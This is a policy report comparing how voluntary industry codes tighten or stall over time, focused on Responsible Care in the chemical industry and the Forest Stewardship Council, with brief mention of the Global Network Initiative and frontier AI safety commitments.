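# How voluntary industry codes deepen or stagnate: Responsible Care, the Forest Stewardship Council, the Global Network Initiative and frontier AI

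## The three codes and what it means for a code to deepen

A voluntary code is a set of rules for company conduct that companies are not legally required to accept. Trade associations write some of these codes for their own members, and campaigners write others and press companies to adopt them. Over the years, a code may gain detailed requirements, outside auditors and penalties, or it may keep much the same text and loose supervision. Three codes have records long enough to compare on this point: Responsible Care in the chemical industry, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in forestry, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI) among internet and telecommunications companies.

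### The codes and their members' duties

Responsible Care began in Canada in 1984, when the chemical producers' trade association, now the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada (CIAC), drew up a statement of guiding principles. According to CIAC's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*, 96 per cent of members had signed when a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people that December. The board then voted unanimously to make the code compulsory for members. The US association, now the American Chemistry Council, followed in 1988 according to CIAC, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by the business scholars King and Lenox, gives the date as October 1989. Companies and their associations govern the code. National associations run it in nearly 70 economies, and the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) coordinates them. According to the American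 Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care®* web page, a US member must now sign the principles, report safety and environmental figures, have its management system (its procedures for setting goals, checking results and correcting faults) certified, undergo a third-party audit and follow separate codes on product safety, process safety and security.

Environmental groups and their allies founded the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993. Its members sit in environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes on international policy, and richer and poorer countries have equal weight within each chamber. A forest owner can use the code without joining. The owner hires an independent certifier, which inspects the forest and issues a certificate if its management meets the FSC's standard. The timber can then carry the FSC label. The standards are detailed, and the current one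 for the 48 contiguous US states, in effect since April 2026, runs to 250 pages (FSC, 2026). In 1994 the American forest and paper industry's association set up a rival, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) describes the SFI as a more industry-friendly alternative.

The Global Network Initiative covers how technology companies respond when governments want them to hand over user data, remove content or restrict communications. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched it in October 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics. Samway (2018), a founding board member from Yahoo, recalls in *GNI* that the talks took more than two years and began in distrust, both among the companies and between them and the human rights groups. Companies and non-companies hold equal numbers of board seats, according to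 a fact sheet from the Global Network Initiative (2024). A company that joins accepts principles on freedom of expression and privacy. It reports to the board on its own progress after a year, and an independent assessor then examines it every two to three years. Under the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024), the assessor supplies the facts and the board decides whether the company has tried in "good faith" to put the principles into practice and has become better at it since it joined or since its last assessment. Anjum (2026) reported in *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* that the initiative grew to 125 members in 2025, counting campaign groups, investors and academics as well as companies.

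Frontier AI firms, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made similar promises. In July 2023 seven US companies promised the White House to test their models before release. In May 2024 sixteen companies from several countries agreed to publish safety frameworks, which state what dangerous capabilities a firm tests for and what it will do if it finds them. This short record gives little basis for a forecast, so people look to the older codes.

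### Collective reputation and the problems it creates

Few industries write codes of this kind. Of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States, Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), counted about seven with a code of environmental practice. Most of them represented makers of commodities such as chemicals, oil and wood pulp, which other firms turn into consumer products. The public knew the dangers of these industries but rarely saw the benefits, and could not tell one producer from another. Nash contrasts them with drug makers, whose products also do serious harm. A 1998 study estimated that side effects killed more than 100,000 people a year in the United States. But patients feel the benefit of a medicine directly, and the drug industry had no plans for a code.

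King and Lenox report that between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. Industry polls showed that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry. A firm with a clean record could therefore do little to improve its own reputation by acting alone.

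Collective reputation is the public's opinion of a whole industry, and one company's failure can damage it for all. It arises because outsiders cannot easily see how any single firm behaves, so they judge it by what they know of the others. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) collects examples. News of contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products, including those of growers with no contamination. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of fifty rivals fell by 1 percent on average. Governments sometimes spread the cost across an industry too. US officials could not establish which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so they charged every chemical producer a fee for the clean-up. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the founding chairman of the nuclear industry's own safety body described each plant's operator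 as "a hostage of each other licensee".

A shared reputation gives companies a motive to set common rules, but it also gives each company a motive to free ride by letting the others bear the cost. For example, a small solvent maker that stays out of the code and spends nothing on safety still benefits when the public becomes less afraid of chemical plants.

Firms that join a code can also cause problems. Adverse selection occurs when poor performers join in greater numbers because the code hides or protects them, as when a firm with leaking tanks joins so that outsiders will think it is careful. Moral hazard occurs when firms make less effort because they are already protected. For example, a member that cut its emissions under pressure from campaigners may put off buying the next filter once its membership has satisfied them.

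King and Lenox compare the effect of an unsupervised code to a smoke screen. Without a code, each firm would respond to its critics in its own way, and the differences would help outsiders identify the worst firms. Common membership removes some of those differences. It also works as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a firm can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. The screen works only as long as outsiders cannot observe what members do, which is why independent checks matter.

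A trade association has few means of dealing with any of this. Antitrust law restricts the penalties competitors can impose on each other, and the association depends on dues from members who can resign. Many economists conclude that a code without explicit sanctions will fail. Other scholars expect codes to work largely through informal forces: embarrassment in front of fellow executives, a gradual change in what managers regard as normal, and the exchange of methods that reduce both costs and pollution. King and Lenox chose Responsible Care to test these two views because, in its first decade, it had no compulsory outside checks and no member was expelled.

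### A definition of deepening

Deepening is a lasting increase in a code's demands, in the checks on its members or in the consequences of a breach. Stagnation means that a code survives while all three stay the same or weaken. An increase is lasting if it is still in force after the next revision of the code or the next full round of checks.

The definition includes rules, checks and consequences because a code needs all three to control conduct. The legal scholar Colin Scott writes that a regulatory regime is conventionally described as having rules or goals, a way to detect departures from them, and a way to change the behaviour of those who depart. He adds that researchers have studied how private rules are made far more than how they are monitored and enforced.

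Even the written rules can become stricter in more than one way. Scholars have disagreed over whether competing codes push each other's standards up or down, and Judge-Lord and colleagues found that the two sides had often measured different things. They distinguish scope, prescriptiveness and policy settings, and compare the FSC's US standard with the SFI's on 48 social and environmental issues.

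Scope is the range of issues that a code addresses. In the comparison, the FSC covered the conversion of forest to other uses, while the SFI had no specific policy on it. Prescriptiveness is how far a code sets specific mandatory requirements on the issues it addresses. Both codes dealt with the rights of indigenous peoples, but the FSC required their free, prior and informed consent, while the SFI required a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect their rights. Counting issues alone would miss that difference and most of the change between 2008 and 2016, when both codes grew more prescriptive but their scope hardly changed.

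A policy setting is the level at which a code fixes a limit. For example, both forest codes limited the size of clearcuts, areas where loggers cut down all or nearly all the trees, but they set different limits. An undated opinion piece in BuildingGreen gave the average permitted size as about 40 acres under the FSC and 120 under the SFI, though these figures are old. Judge-Lord and colleagues also call settings "performance levels", by which they mean the level in the written standard, not the condition of the forest.

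A rule may have no setting. The pollution code in the original Responsible Care required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Judge-Lord and colleagues leave auditing and enforcement out of their measure, so it doesn't change when a code adds inspectors but keeps the same text. This report therefore also considers verification and sanctions. Nash ranks the methods of US trade associations on two ladders, one for monitoring and one for sanctions. The monitoring ladder rises from self-monitoring through reports to the association, optional peer verification and compulsory third-party verification to public review. The sanctions ladder has peer pressure near the bottom, followed by disclosure of laggards to fellow members, expulsion,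 public disclosure and mandatory fines. A code deepens when it moves up either ladder and stays there. The order of the rungs is debatable, since a company with a famous brand might fear publicity more than a modest fine.

The last dimension is coverage, meaning how much of a member's business the rules apply to. This is separate from the number of companies that belong to a code. A code may apply to one plant or to all of them, and it may cover only the member's own sites or extend to suppliers and customers. Responsible Care extended beyond members' own sites early. Its distribution rules required members to look into the safety practices of the firms that carried and sold their chemicals, and all 16 companies in a 1995 study that Nash describes had set up audits of their carriers.

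The dimensions don't always change together. If an association brings in outside auditors in the same year that it replaces its numerical limits with general aims, its code deepens in verification but weakens in prescriptiveness. A single score for the whole code would hide both changes. A claim that a code deepened is therefore of little use without the dimension and date of the change.

The definition of deepening excludes actual performance. We hope a deeper code will lead to lower toxic emissions, healthier forests and fewer improper disclosures of user data, but these can also result from new law, cheaper technology or a fall in production. If better performance were part of the definition, we couldn't test whether deepening improves performance. King and Lenox had to keep the two separate in their study, which compared the emissions of members and non-members, adjusting for the toxicity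 of each chemical and the size and sector of each plant. Such a comparison tests whether a code works, but finding out whether it has deepened requires comparing its rules, checks and penalties at different dates.

### Four invented codes

Compliance measures how closely members follow a code's current rules, so it can't show whether the code has deepened, which depends on how those rules compare with earlier ones. Suppose a paint makers' association requires each of its hundred members to have a written safety policy. All of them comply because the rule is so easy to meet. If the requirement is the same ten years later, the code has stagnated at full compliance. If the association instead replaces that requirement with strict limits on solvent leaks and sends inspectors to measure them, compliance may drop to 60 per cent in the year the code deepens most.

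If a code for hotels grows from 40 members to 80 without changing its rules, it may do more good in total, but it has spread rather than deepened. Associations like to present such growth as progress. The ICCA cites over 90 of the world's 100 largest chemical companies as signatories of Responsible Care, but this count does not measure how much each national programme requires. *Voluntary Codes*, a study of private governance from the early 2000s, noted that in many countries chemical associations did not even make the code a condition of membership.

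Wide membership can benefit an industry for reasons unrelated to depth. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. If the hotels mainly want to avoid legislation, a weak code with 80 members may serve them better than a strong one with 40.

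In the next case, the law changes. A code for data-storage companies has for eight years required members to tell customers about a security breach within a week. Parliament then passes an act that requires notice within three days and fines companies that miss the deadline. Companies now do more than before because of the act, but the code has not changed. It may well survive for decades in that condition, since a code can last without deepening. If the association copies the three-day limit into the code, the wording becomes stricter, but the code deepens only for members in countries without such an act, because only they owe their customers anything new.

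In practice, codes and laws overlap more than this. The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges large online platforms to assess the risks of their services, and in the latest GNI assessments several companies explained how they combine this duty with their GNI commitments. According to *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026), Google built the act's requirements into risk procedures that the GNI's principles had helped to shape over the years. A code may thus usefully prepare companies for a law, but whether the code itself has deepened still depends on changes in its own demands, checks and penalties.

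In the last case, a code for fishing companies introduces catch limits and inspectors, and half of its hundred members leave. The code has deepened, but its total effect may have shrunk. If each of the hundred members caught 5 tonnes less fish a year because of the code, the total reduction was 500 tonnes. If the fifty that remain now each catch 8 tonnes less and the others return to their old practices, the total reduction falls to 400 tonnes.

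Nash writes that some chemical companies reportedly resigned when the US association pressed them to improve, and Samway complains that too many medium-sized and large technology companies refuse to join the GNI because of its independent assessment. Fear of such losses gives associations a reason to keep a code weak. It also explains the interest in compulsory membership, a rule that companies must accept the code to belong to a body they have other reasons to join. A chemical company that depends on its association for lobbying will be more reluctant to leave over an audit.

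King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective self-regulation programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and have forums for negotiating new rules. These features could plausibly also explain why codes deepen, but King is describing programmes that work, and a code could work well for years without becoming stricter.

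Third-party verification may help cause deepening, but it is also a form of deepening. An association that adopts outside audits in its fifteenth year has deepened in that year, and the audits can help explain only what came later. The same is true of a power to expel members that an association acquires after its founding. The order of events therefore matters for each code, and the task is to identify which features were present before deepening and predicted it.

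## Responsible Care: from self-assessment to compulsory audits

### Canadian origins

Responsible Care began as a one-page statement of good intentions. Canada's chemical industry association wrote it in 1979, when a run of chemical accidents had begun to erode public trust, and no member had to sign. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in their chapter of *Voluntary Codes*, recount that a dozen companies signed in 1983, after the extent of the contamination at Love Canal, a toxic waste dump in New York State, had become clear. Others held back, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement after an accident to decide how careful the company should have been. A bad opinion poll and the Bhopal disaster then led the association to make signing compulsory in 1984.

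Six task forces of company experts then turned the principles into codes of practice, which covered chemicals from the laboratory through manufacture and transport to waste disposal. An advisory panel of twelve unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, read the drafts, and each draft went through six or seven versions on average. The finished codes contained 152 elements, and a new member had three years to put them all into practice.

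At first the association relied on members' own reports of progress. In 1994 it announced that companies with at least three years' membership had implemented about 98 per cent of the elements. Outsiders could not easily check this figure, and critics, including some on the advisory panel, pressed for independent evaluation. The association introduced compulsory verification the same year. A team made up of industry experts, an advisory panel representative and a local resident reviewed each company's compliance with the codes. Within a few years every member except the newest had begun or completed the process.

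The Canadian association was slow to punish members even with verification in place. In 1995 Tioxide, a member at the time, received the largest penalty yet imposed under federal environmental law. The association's policy was to treat a legal violation as a "red flag" and judge each case on its merits, because an expelled company would escape its peers' influence and could still damage the industry's reputation. According to an association official whom Moffet and colleagues cite, only two members had left over Responsible Care by the late 1990s. The association had asked one of them to leave for neglecting its duties to consult the public.

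### The American code and its self-ratings

In a 2006 article in *Quality Digest*, Debra Phillips, then managing director of the American programme, dated its adoption to 31 October 1988. From the start, companies had to accept the programme to belong to the association. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed over 100 management practices. Two of the codes dealt with suppliers, carriers and customers, one with neighbours and emergencies, and the other three with pollution, process safety and employees' health inside the plant.

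King and Lenox stress that the other codes, like the pollution code, set standards for inputs and not for results. The distribution code, for example, required companies to reduce transport risks through measures "appropriate to the risk level". Nash notes that each company decided what was appropriate.

Members also rated their own progress on each practice every year, using a six-point scale that von Knebel sets out in full in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*. A 1 meant that the company had taken no action, 2 that it was evaluating its existing practices, 3 that it was developing plans, 4 that it was carrying them out, 5 that the practice was in place and 6 that it was reassessing the practice. A company that was still writing its plan for tanker spills would give itself a 3, and it could later reach 6 without reducing the number of spills. The chief executive signed the ratings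 and sent them to the association. Companies had no deadline for reaching the top of the scale, and only a consultant who added up the results saw how individual companies had done.

With so much left to each firm, responses varied widely. Nash describes a 1995 study that sorted 16 companies into four groups. The "drifters" did little more than document what they already did, and the "promoters" used the code mainly for publicity. The "adopters" found it a useful tool, and the "leaders" spent heavily on it and involved senior managers. Nearly all 16, however, had become more active in their local communities. Moffet and colleagues cite another survey from that year, in which the association found that 35 per cent of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was.

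The association tightened its supervision in small steps. It introduced an optional peer review, called management systems verification, which Nash dates to 1994 and von Knebel to 1996. A consultant assembled a team of managers from other chemical companies and some outsiders, including a member of the community. The team interviewed staff at the company under review, walked round the plant and spoke to neighbours and suppliers. It checked whether the company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. About half of the members had gone through a review by July 2000, according to Nash, and Phillips puts the eventual share at more than 60 per cent.

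In 1996 the board also gave members until the end of 1999 to implement every practice, and began naming lagging companies to one of its committees. From 1998 each member had to publish at least one performance goal and report on its progress. A board member still described the association's approach that year as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of the code and circulate the list among them. These changes count as deepening because a company could no longer fall behind without its peers noticing.

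The public still saw very little. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test by the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, which telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered all nine. When the group repeated the test in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to supply the information. In a report for the group, LaPlante (1998) described Responsible Care as a campaign to reverse the industry's bad image.

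### Pollution before compulsory certification

King and Lenox compared members' and non-members' emissions using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants of about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Because some chemicals do far more harm than others, they weighted each one according to the size of spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by the gap between its actual and predicted emissions.

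At the outset, Responsible Care members tended to work in more polluting branches of the industry than other firms did, and to pollute more than was normal for their branch. Between 1990 and 1996 they also improved their scores more slowly than non-members, and this difference was statistically significant for both firms and plants.

The result lost significance when King and Lenox used fixed effects. A fixed-effects model gives each firm its own baseline, which removes the influence of anything permanent about the firm, such as its choice of products or unusually careful record-keeping. The model then compares each firm only with itself at other times, so a firm that belonged to the association throughout the period studied adds nothing to the estimate of what membership does. That estimate comes only from the few firms that joined or left. The number of members in the data rose only from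 130 to 160.

For firms, this made the estimated effect of membership more negative, from −0.045 to −0.070, but almost tripled its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. For plants, the estimate shrank from −0.021 to −0.009. The loss of statistical significance therefore partly reflects lower precision, and it does not show that members kept pace with other firms. King and Lenox were fairly confident that the code had not sped up improvement, but cautious about saying that it had slowed it down.

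Their second test has received less attention but is in some ways more informative. It included the years 1987 to 1989, before the code took effect, so they could compare long-standing members of the association before and after. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by 11 or 12 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. The gap remained significant with fixed effects. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned critics' attention towards the firms outside it. Other explanations are possible. For example, if members had reported their early emissions more fully than other firms, they would have looked dirtier at the start than they really were, and might also have had fewer easy cuts left to make. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, still fell by nearly half over the decade.

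Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also objected that King and Lenox had estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from a figure for the yearly change in production, which companies reported inconsistently. A company might enter a 20 per cent fall in output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also tried to separate the effect of the code from the effect of the kind of firm that joins it. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but do not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code then costs Dow less, because it must make some of the promised cuts anyway. If Dow joins, the code also covers its plant in Louisiana, where nothing else has changed. Any later difference in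 pollution between that plant and similar plants of non-members can be attributed to the code. The method assumes that Dow does not transfer new equipment or know-how from New Jersey to Louisiana, because that would lower pollution in Louisiana whether or not Dow joined.

Their working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. The 2013 published version covered 3,278 plants and found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the code. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so this amounted to about four years of progress. The result changed so much between versions that the exact figure is uncertain. But neither version found a reduction, and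 nor did King and Lenox with different methods, so the lack of benefit is much better established than the harm.

### Accidents in the same years

The results for safety were quite different. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same period, 1988 to 2001, and found 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. On the raw figures, members did worse, with 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants against 1.12 for non-members.

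Firms with dangerous plants might be more likely to join, so the researchers again needed an instrument. They used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already obliged firms to control these pollutants, so a firm with a high share could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. The share should not affect accidents directly, because equipment that cleans exhaust gases does not stop a worker from falling or a tank from exploding. With this adjustment, the researchers estimated that members' plants had 1.32 accidents per 100 plants a year, 69.3 per cent fewer than the 4.31 they would have had without the code.

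That figure deserves some caution. It was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard, and the effect on fatal accidents alone was not significant. The estimated rate without the code, 4.31, is also nearly four times non-members' actual rate, so the result is reliable only if exceptionally dangerous plants came under the code, as the model implies. When the same economists matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large.

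Any benefit may also have been temporary. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the code worked mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

The same companies could pollute more than comparable firms and yet have fewer accidents because, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue, the costs and benefits of preventing each differ. After an accident, the company itself must repair the plant, pay compensation and perhaps pay higher insurance premiums. Preventing one often depends more on closer attention from managers than on new machinery, and workers have good reason to cooperate. The code was well suited to this because chief executives signed yearly reports, answered to their peers at regional meetings and had their plants carry out their own safety audits. Cutting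 emissions, however, usually requires a company to redesign its process or buy treatment equipment. Much of the benefit goes to people outside the company, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals. Peer pressure might persuade an executive to hold more safety drills but not to spend millions on a new production line.

Responsible Care also seems to have helped with the problem that prompted it. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major crisis in the industry, and that this harm decreased once the programme existed. If members already had this protection from a code with no compulsory outside checks, they had little obvious reason to pay for auditors.

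### The reforms of 2002 to 2005

By 2002 the law required most of what members had promised in 1988, so the code had lost much of its original purpose of going beyond the law. Phillips writes that 87 per cent of Responsible Care exceeded legal requirements in 1988 and only 25 per cent in 2002. Von Knebel quotes a 2003 article that reports the same trend, with laws covering about 13 per cent of the programme in its early years and about 75 per cent by 2000. The matching figures probably come from a single count by the association, and Phillips does not explain how it was made. The trend is plausible, though. In 1992, for instance, the federal workplace safety agency issued its own standard on process safety, a subject on which the association already had a code.

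Phillips adds that performance had levelled off in some areas and that the programme had won little outside recognition, which led to calls for independent oversight. The background also included critical research, such as the campaigners' public telephone tests and the results King and Lenox published in 2000. Industry leaders had begun to admit that the code's performance was disappointing. Customers also wanted better evidence. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers must be certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems. Ford doubted that the association's peer reviews were an adequate substitute.

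The attacks of September 2001 came too late to be the original cause of the audits. King and Lenox noted a move towards third-party verification in 2000, and by late 2001 the association was piloting a version of ISO 14001 that it had adapted to Responsible Care. The attacks explain the new security rules better than they explain the audits.

Members argued fiercely over certification. The industry was in a downturn, and the new systems and audits would cost money. Some members pointed out that management systems had not been shown to improve performance, while others feared that paperwork would replace ethical commitment. Many did not want another audit. But a majority supported the change, and the board approved it in June 2002.

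Under the new rules each company had to run an integrated management system. It could follow the association's own standard, which works as a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting, or the adapted version of ISO 14001, which added 27 requirements on topics such as transport risks and public communication. An approved outside auditor had to certify the company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. According to von Knebel, the audits had to cover at least six sites at a firm with 26 to 40, and at least eight at a firm with more than 40. Members also had to report performance figures, which the association posted on its website company by company.

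Audits began in 2004, and the first round was due by the end of 2007, according to Li and colleagues. Companies then had to renew their certificates every three years. By the spring of 2006, auditors had certified more than 50 headquarters and about 100 plants. The association could now remove companies that failed to obtain certification in time.

The association already had a policy of expelling any company that persistently acted against the code, but it had never done so, and self-ratings gave it little evidence to act on. Certification gave companies a definite test and a deadline for passing it. This was the clearest deepening in the programme's history, and it lasted. Auditors completed a second round between 2008 and 2010, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* still lists third-party audits as a requirement. However, certification mostly changed how companies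 were checked and what happened if they failed. An auditor certified that a company had a system for managing its emissions, but the company could still decide how much to emit within the law.

The American audits went further than Canada's in using professional auditors rather than teams that included managers from other chemical companies. But each member chose its own auditing firm, which von Knebel thinks limits the audits' credibility. The Canadian system had reserved a place for a neighbour of the plant and another for the advisory panel. The American association once had a public panel too, but a former member writes on the website *Environmental Ethics* that the association abolished it, and regards this as evidence of a "tepid commitment" to the code.

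Membership fell over the same period, from 191 companies in June 2000 to a little over 120 in 2006. The fall is weak evidence that many firms left to avoid the audits, because mergers were common in the industry and the remaining members still accounted for about 90 per cent of US production capacity.

### The Security Code and the federal rules

After September 2001, politicians worried that terrorists would attack a chemical plant near a city. A study by the US Army's surgeon general estimated that one successful attack could endanger up to 2.4 million people. The association responded with a seventh code, on security, which was still under development in May 2002, according to Chemical Processing's *Raising the Bar on Performance* (2002). The association adopted the code later that year.

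The Security Code tied a plant's duties to its level of risk. The company scored each site on how hard it would be to attack, how severe the consequences would be and how attractive a target it was. The total placed the site in one of four tiers. Starting with the highest-risk sites, the company then carried out a security vulnerability assessment, a study of how an attacker might get in and what damage could follow. It chose improvements such as fences, guards or a safer production process, and an outsider checked that it had made them. The outsider could be a firefighter, police officer, insurance auditor or government official.

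In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security introduced the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which made similar precautions compulsory at high-risk plants. Von Knebel traces several of the federal rules to the Security Code. Like the Code, CFATS divided plants into risk tiers, required drills and repeated reviews, and followed much the same sequence of steps. It also kept the name "security vulnerability assessment". Some of this resemblance might have arisen anyway, since protecting the most dangerous sites first is common sense, but the shared terminology makes direct borrowing likely. However, the government used its own inspectors and took most of its list of dangerous chemicals from an existing environmental programme.

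For members, the federal rules turned part of a voluntary promise into a legal duty, as earlier laws had done with the original codes. Congress then let the legal authority for CFATS expire on 28 July 2023, so the department could no longer enforce the rules. Members of the association still had to follow the Security Code, which did not depend on that authority. But CFATS had also covered high-risk plants owned by companies that belonged to no association, and a voluntary code could not replace it at those plants.

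Meanwhile, the association reduced the number of security practices in its own code from 13 to 10 in 2021, putting more emphasis on cyber-attacks, and added a practice on crisis planning in 2022. Having fewer practices does not necessarily make the code weaker, because one broad practice may replace several narrow ones. An association representative told the Senate in 2018 that members had invested more than $17 billion in security under the code, although any company with valuable plants to protect would have had reason to spend some of that anyway.

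### The programme in its current form

The American association now has more than 130 members, which von Knebel says produce 85 to 90 per cent of US chemicals by volume. The certified management system and three newer codes have replaced the six original codes. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Process Safety Code* dates from 2012 and was updated in 2021. The first of its six management practices concerns leadership, culture and accountability. Members report on hazardous air pollutants, water use, greenhouse gases, energy efficiency, injuries and transport accidents, among other things. In 2017 the trade journalist Rebecca Coons reported that the association was also looking to add sustainability to the programme.

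These additions have widened the code's scope, but they are smaller changes than the 2002 reforms. The main control is still a periodic audit of each company's management system.

Europe has kept a looser arrangement. Cefic, the European association, published a revised framework in May 2025. Its *Responsible Care Management Framework Brochure* (2025) presents the framework as a way to make national programmes more consistent while leaving national associations free to develop their own. Cefic also offers companies a multiple-choice online questionnaire, which its *Responsible Care Webtool User Manual for Headquarters* describes as a voluntary self-assessment.

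The American certification rules, as Phillips set them out in 2006, applied only to a member's operations in the United States. Some companies also chose to have plants in China, Ireland, the Netherlands and elsewhere audited to the same standard.

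## The Forest Stewardship Council: outside audits from the start

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) began with outside audits, which American chemical companies accepted only in 2002, fourteen years into their own code. The FSC could therefore deepen only through stricter rules, better supervision of the auditors or heavier penalties, and its rules have changed the most.

### Founding and voting

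At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention. Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007), in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, trace forest certification to that failure, after which leading environmental groups turned to a label for well-managed timber. But FSC Ukraine's *Our history* dates the first negotiations to 1990, two years before the summit. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service covering United Nations environmental talks, described four years of consultation with governments, companies, campaigners and indigenous groups.

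The founders also wanted an alternative to boycotts. According to FSC US's *Our History*, boycotts of forest products had backfired because they made forest land less valuable. An owner who cannot sell timber has more reason to clear the trees for cattle or crops. The founding assembly met in Toronto in October 1993, and the organisation registered as a legal entity in Mexico the next year. It moved its headquarters from Oaxaca to Bonn in 2003.

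Each of the three chambers holds a third of the votes, split equally between members from richer countries ("North") and poorer ones ("South"). The assembly therefore has six blocs with a sixth of the votes each, and the more members a bloc has, the less each member's vote counts. If the economic chamber had 200 northern members and 50 southern ones, for example, each southern vote would count four times as much as a northern one, leaving aside a further weighting between individuals and organisations. Decisions also need agreement across the chambers, so timber companies and environmental groups cannot simply outvote the trade unions and indigenous organisations in the social chamber.

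This makes the rules hard to change in either direction. FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that members debated 49 motions before the October 2025 assembly in Panama, voted on 36 and passed 16. The 16 did not include proposals to change the weighting between individuals and organisations or to create a fourth chamber for indigenous peoples. Indigenous members still sit in the existing chambers, and a permanent indigenous committee advises the board.

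### From the forest to the shop

Meidinger (2006), in *The Administrative Law of Global Private-Public Regulation*, compares forest certification to government licensing and inspection, and notes that nominally voluntary programmes were increasingly mandatory in practice. An imaginary plank illustrates the procedure. It starts as a tree in a concession in Gabon, a tract of public forest that the state leases to a logging company.

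The company must first meet a written standard. The FSC has ten international principles, which it divides into criteria. National groups then write indicators, the specific requirements that an auditor checks. In the American version, the first principle is to obey the law. Its first criterion requires the forest's manager to be a legally defined entity with "clear, documented and unchallenged" registration, and the indicators list the evidence an auditor should look for. Auditors judge a forest only against the indicators, according to a guide to the standard by FSC US (2026).

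The company next chooses and pays a certifier, which examines its records and visits the forest. If the company passes, it receives a five-year certificate, but the certifier returns every year. According to Isman (2024), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, the company has up to a year to correct a minor breach and three months to correct a major one. It loses its certificate, at least temporarily, if it misses the three-month deadline or if a single audit finds five or more major breaches. Certifiers publish summaries of their audits. A separate body, Assurance Services International, inspects the certifiers and can suspend those that are too lenient.

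A second type of certificate, called chain of custody, covers the wood after the tree is felled. The company sells the log to a sawmill with its certificate code on the invoice. The sawmill needs its own chain-of-custody certificate, and its auditor checks that the mill either keeps certified wood separate or accounts for the quantities it buys and sells. The importer that buys the plank and the factory that makes it into a table go through similar checks. If one of these firms has no certificate, the table cannot carry the label, even though the wood came from a certified forest. At the end of 2025 there were 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates, about 40 for each of the 1,678 forest management certificates.

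### Stricter rules in the United States

The clearest record of how the text changed comes from the United States, where the FSC competes with the industry-founded Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). Together the two programmes cover about a third of the country's commercially harvested timberland. Judge-Lord and colleagues compared the two standards from 2008 to 2016 on 48 issues taken from a report for the US Green Building Council.

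The scope of the two programmes hardly changed, though both started to regulate carbon emissions in 2010. Judge-Lord and colleagues could not tell whether one had copied the other or both had responded to something else. Prescriptiveness increased more in the FSC, whose US standard added many requirements to the earlier national template, while the SFI made a series of smaller revisions. The SFI, the industry's programme, therefore became stricter, but the gap between it and the FSC widened.

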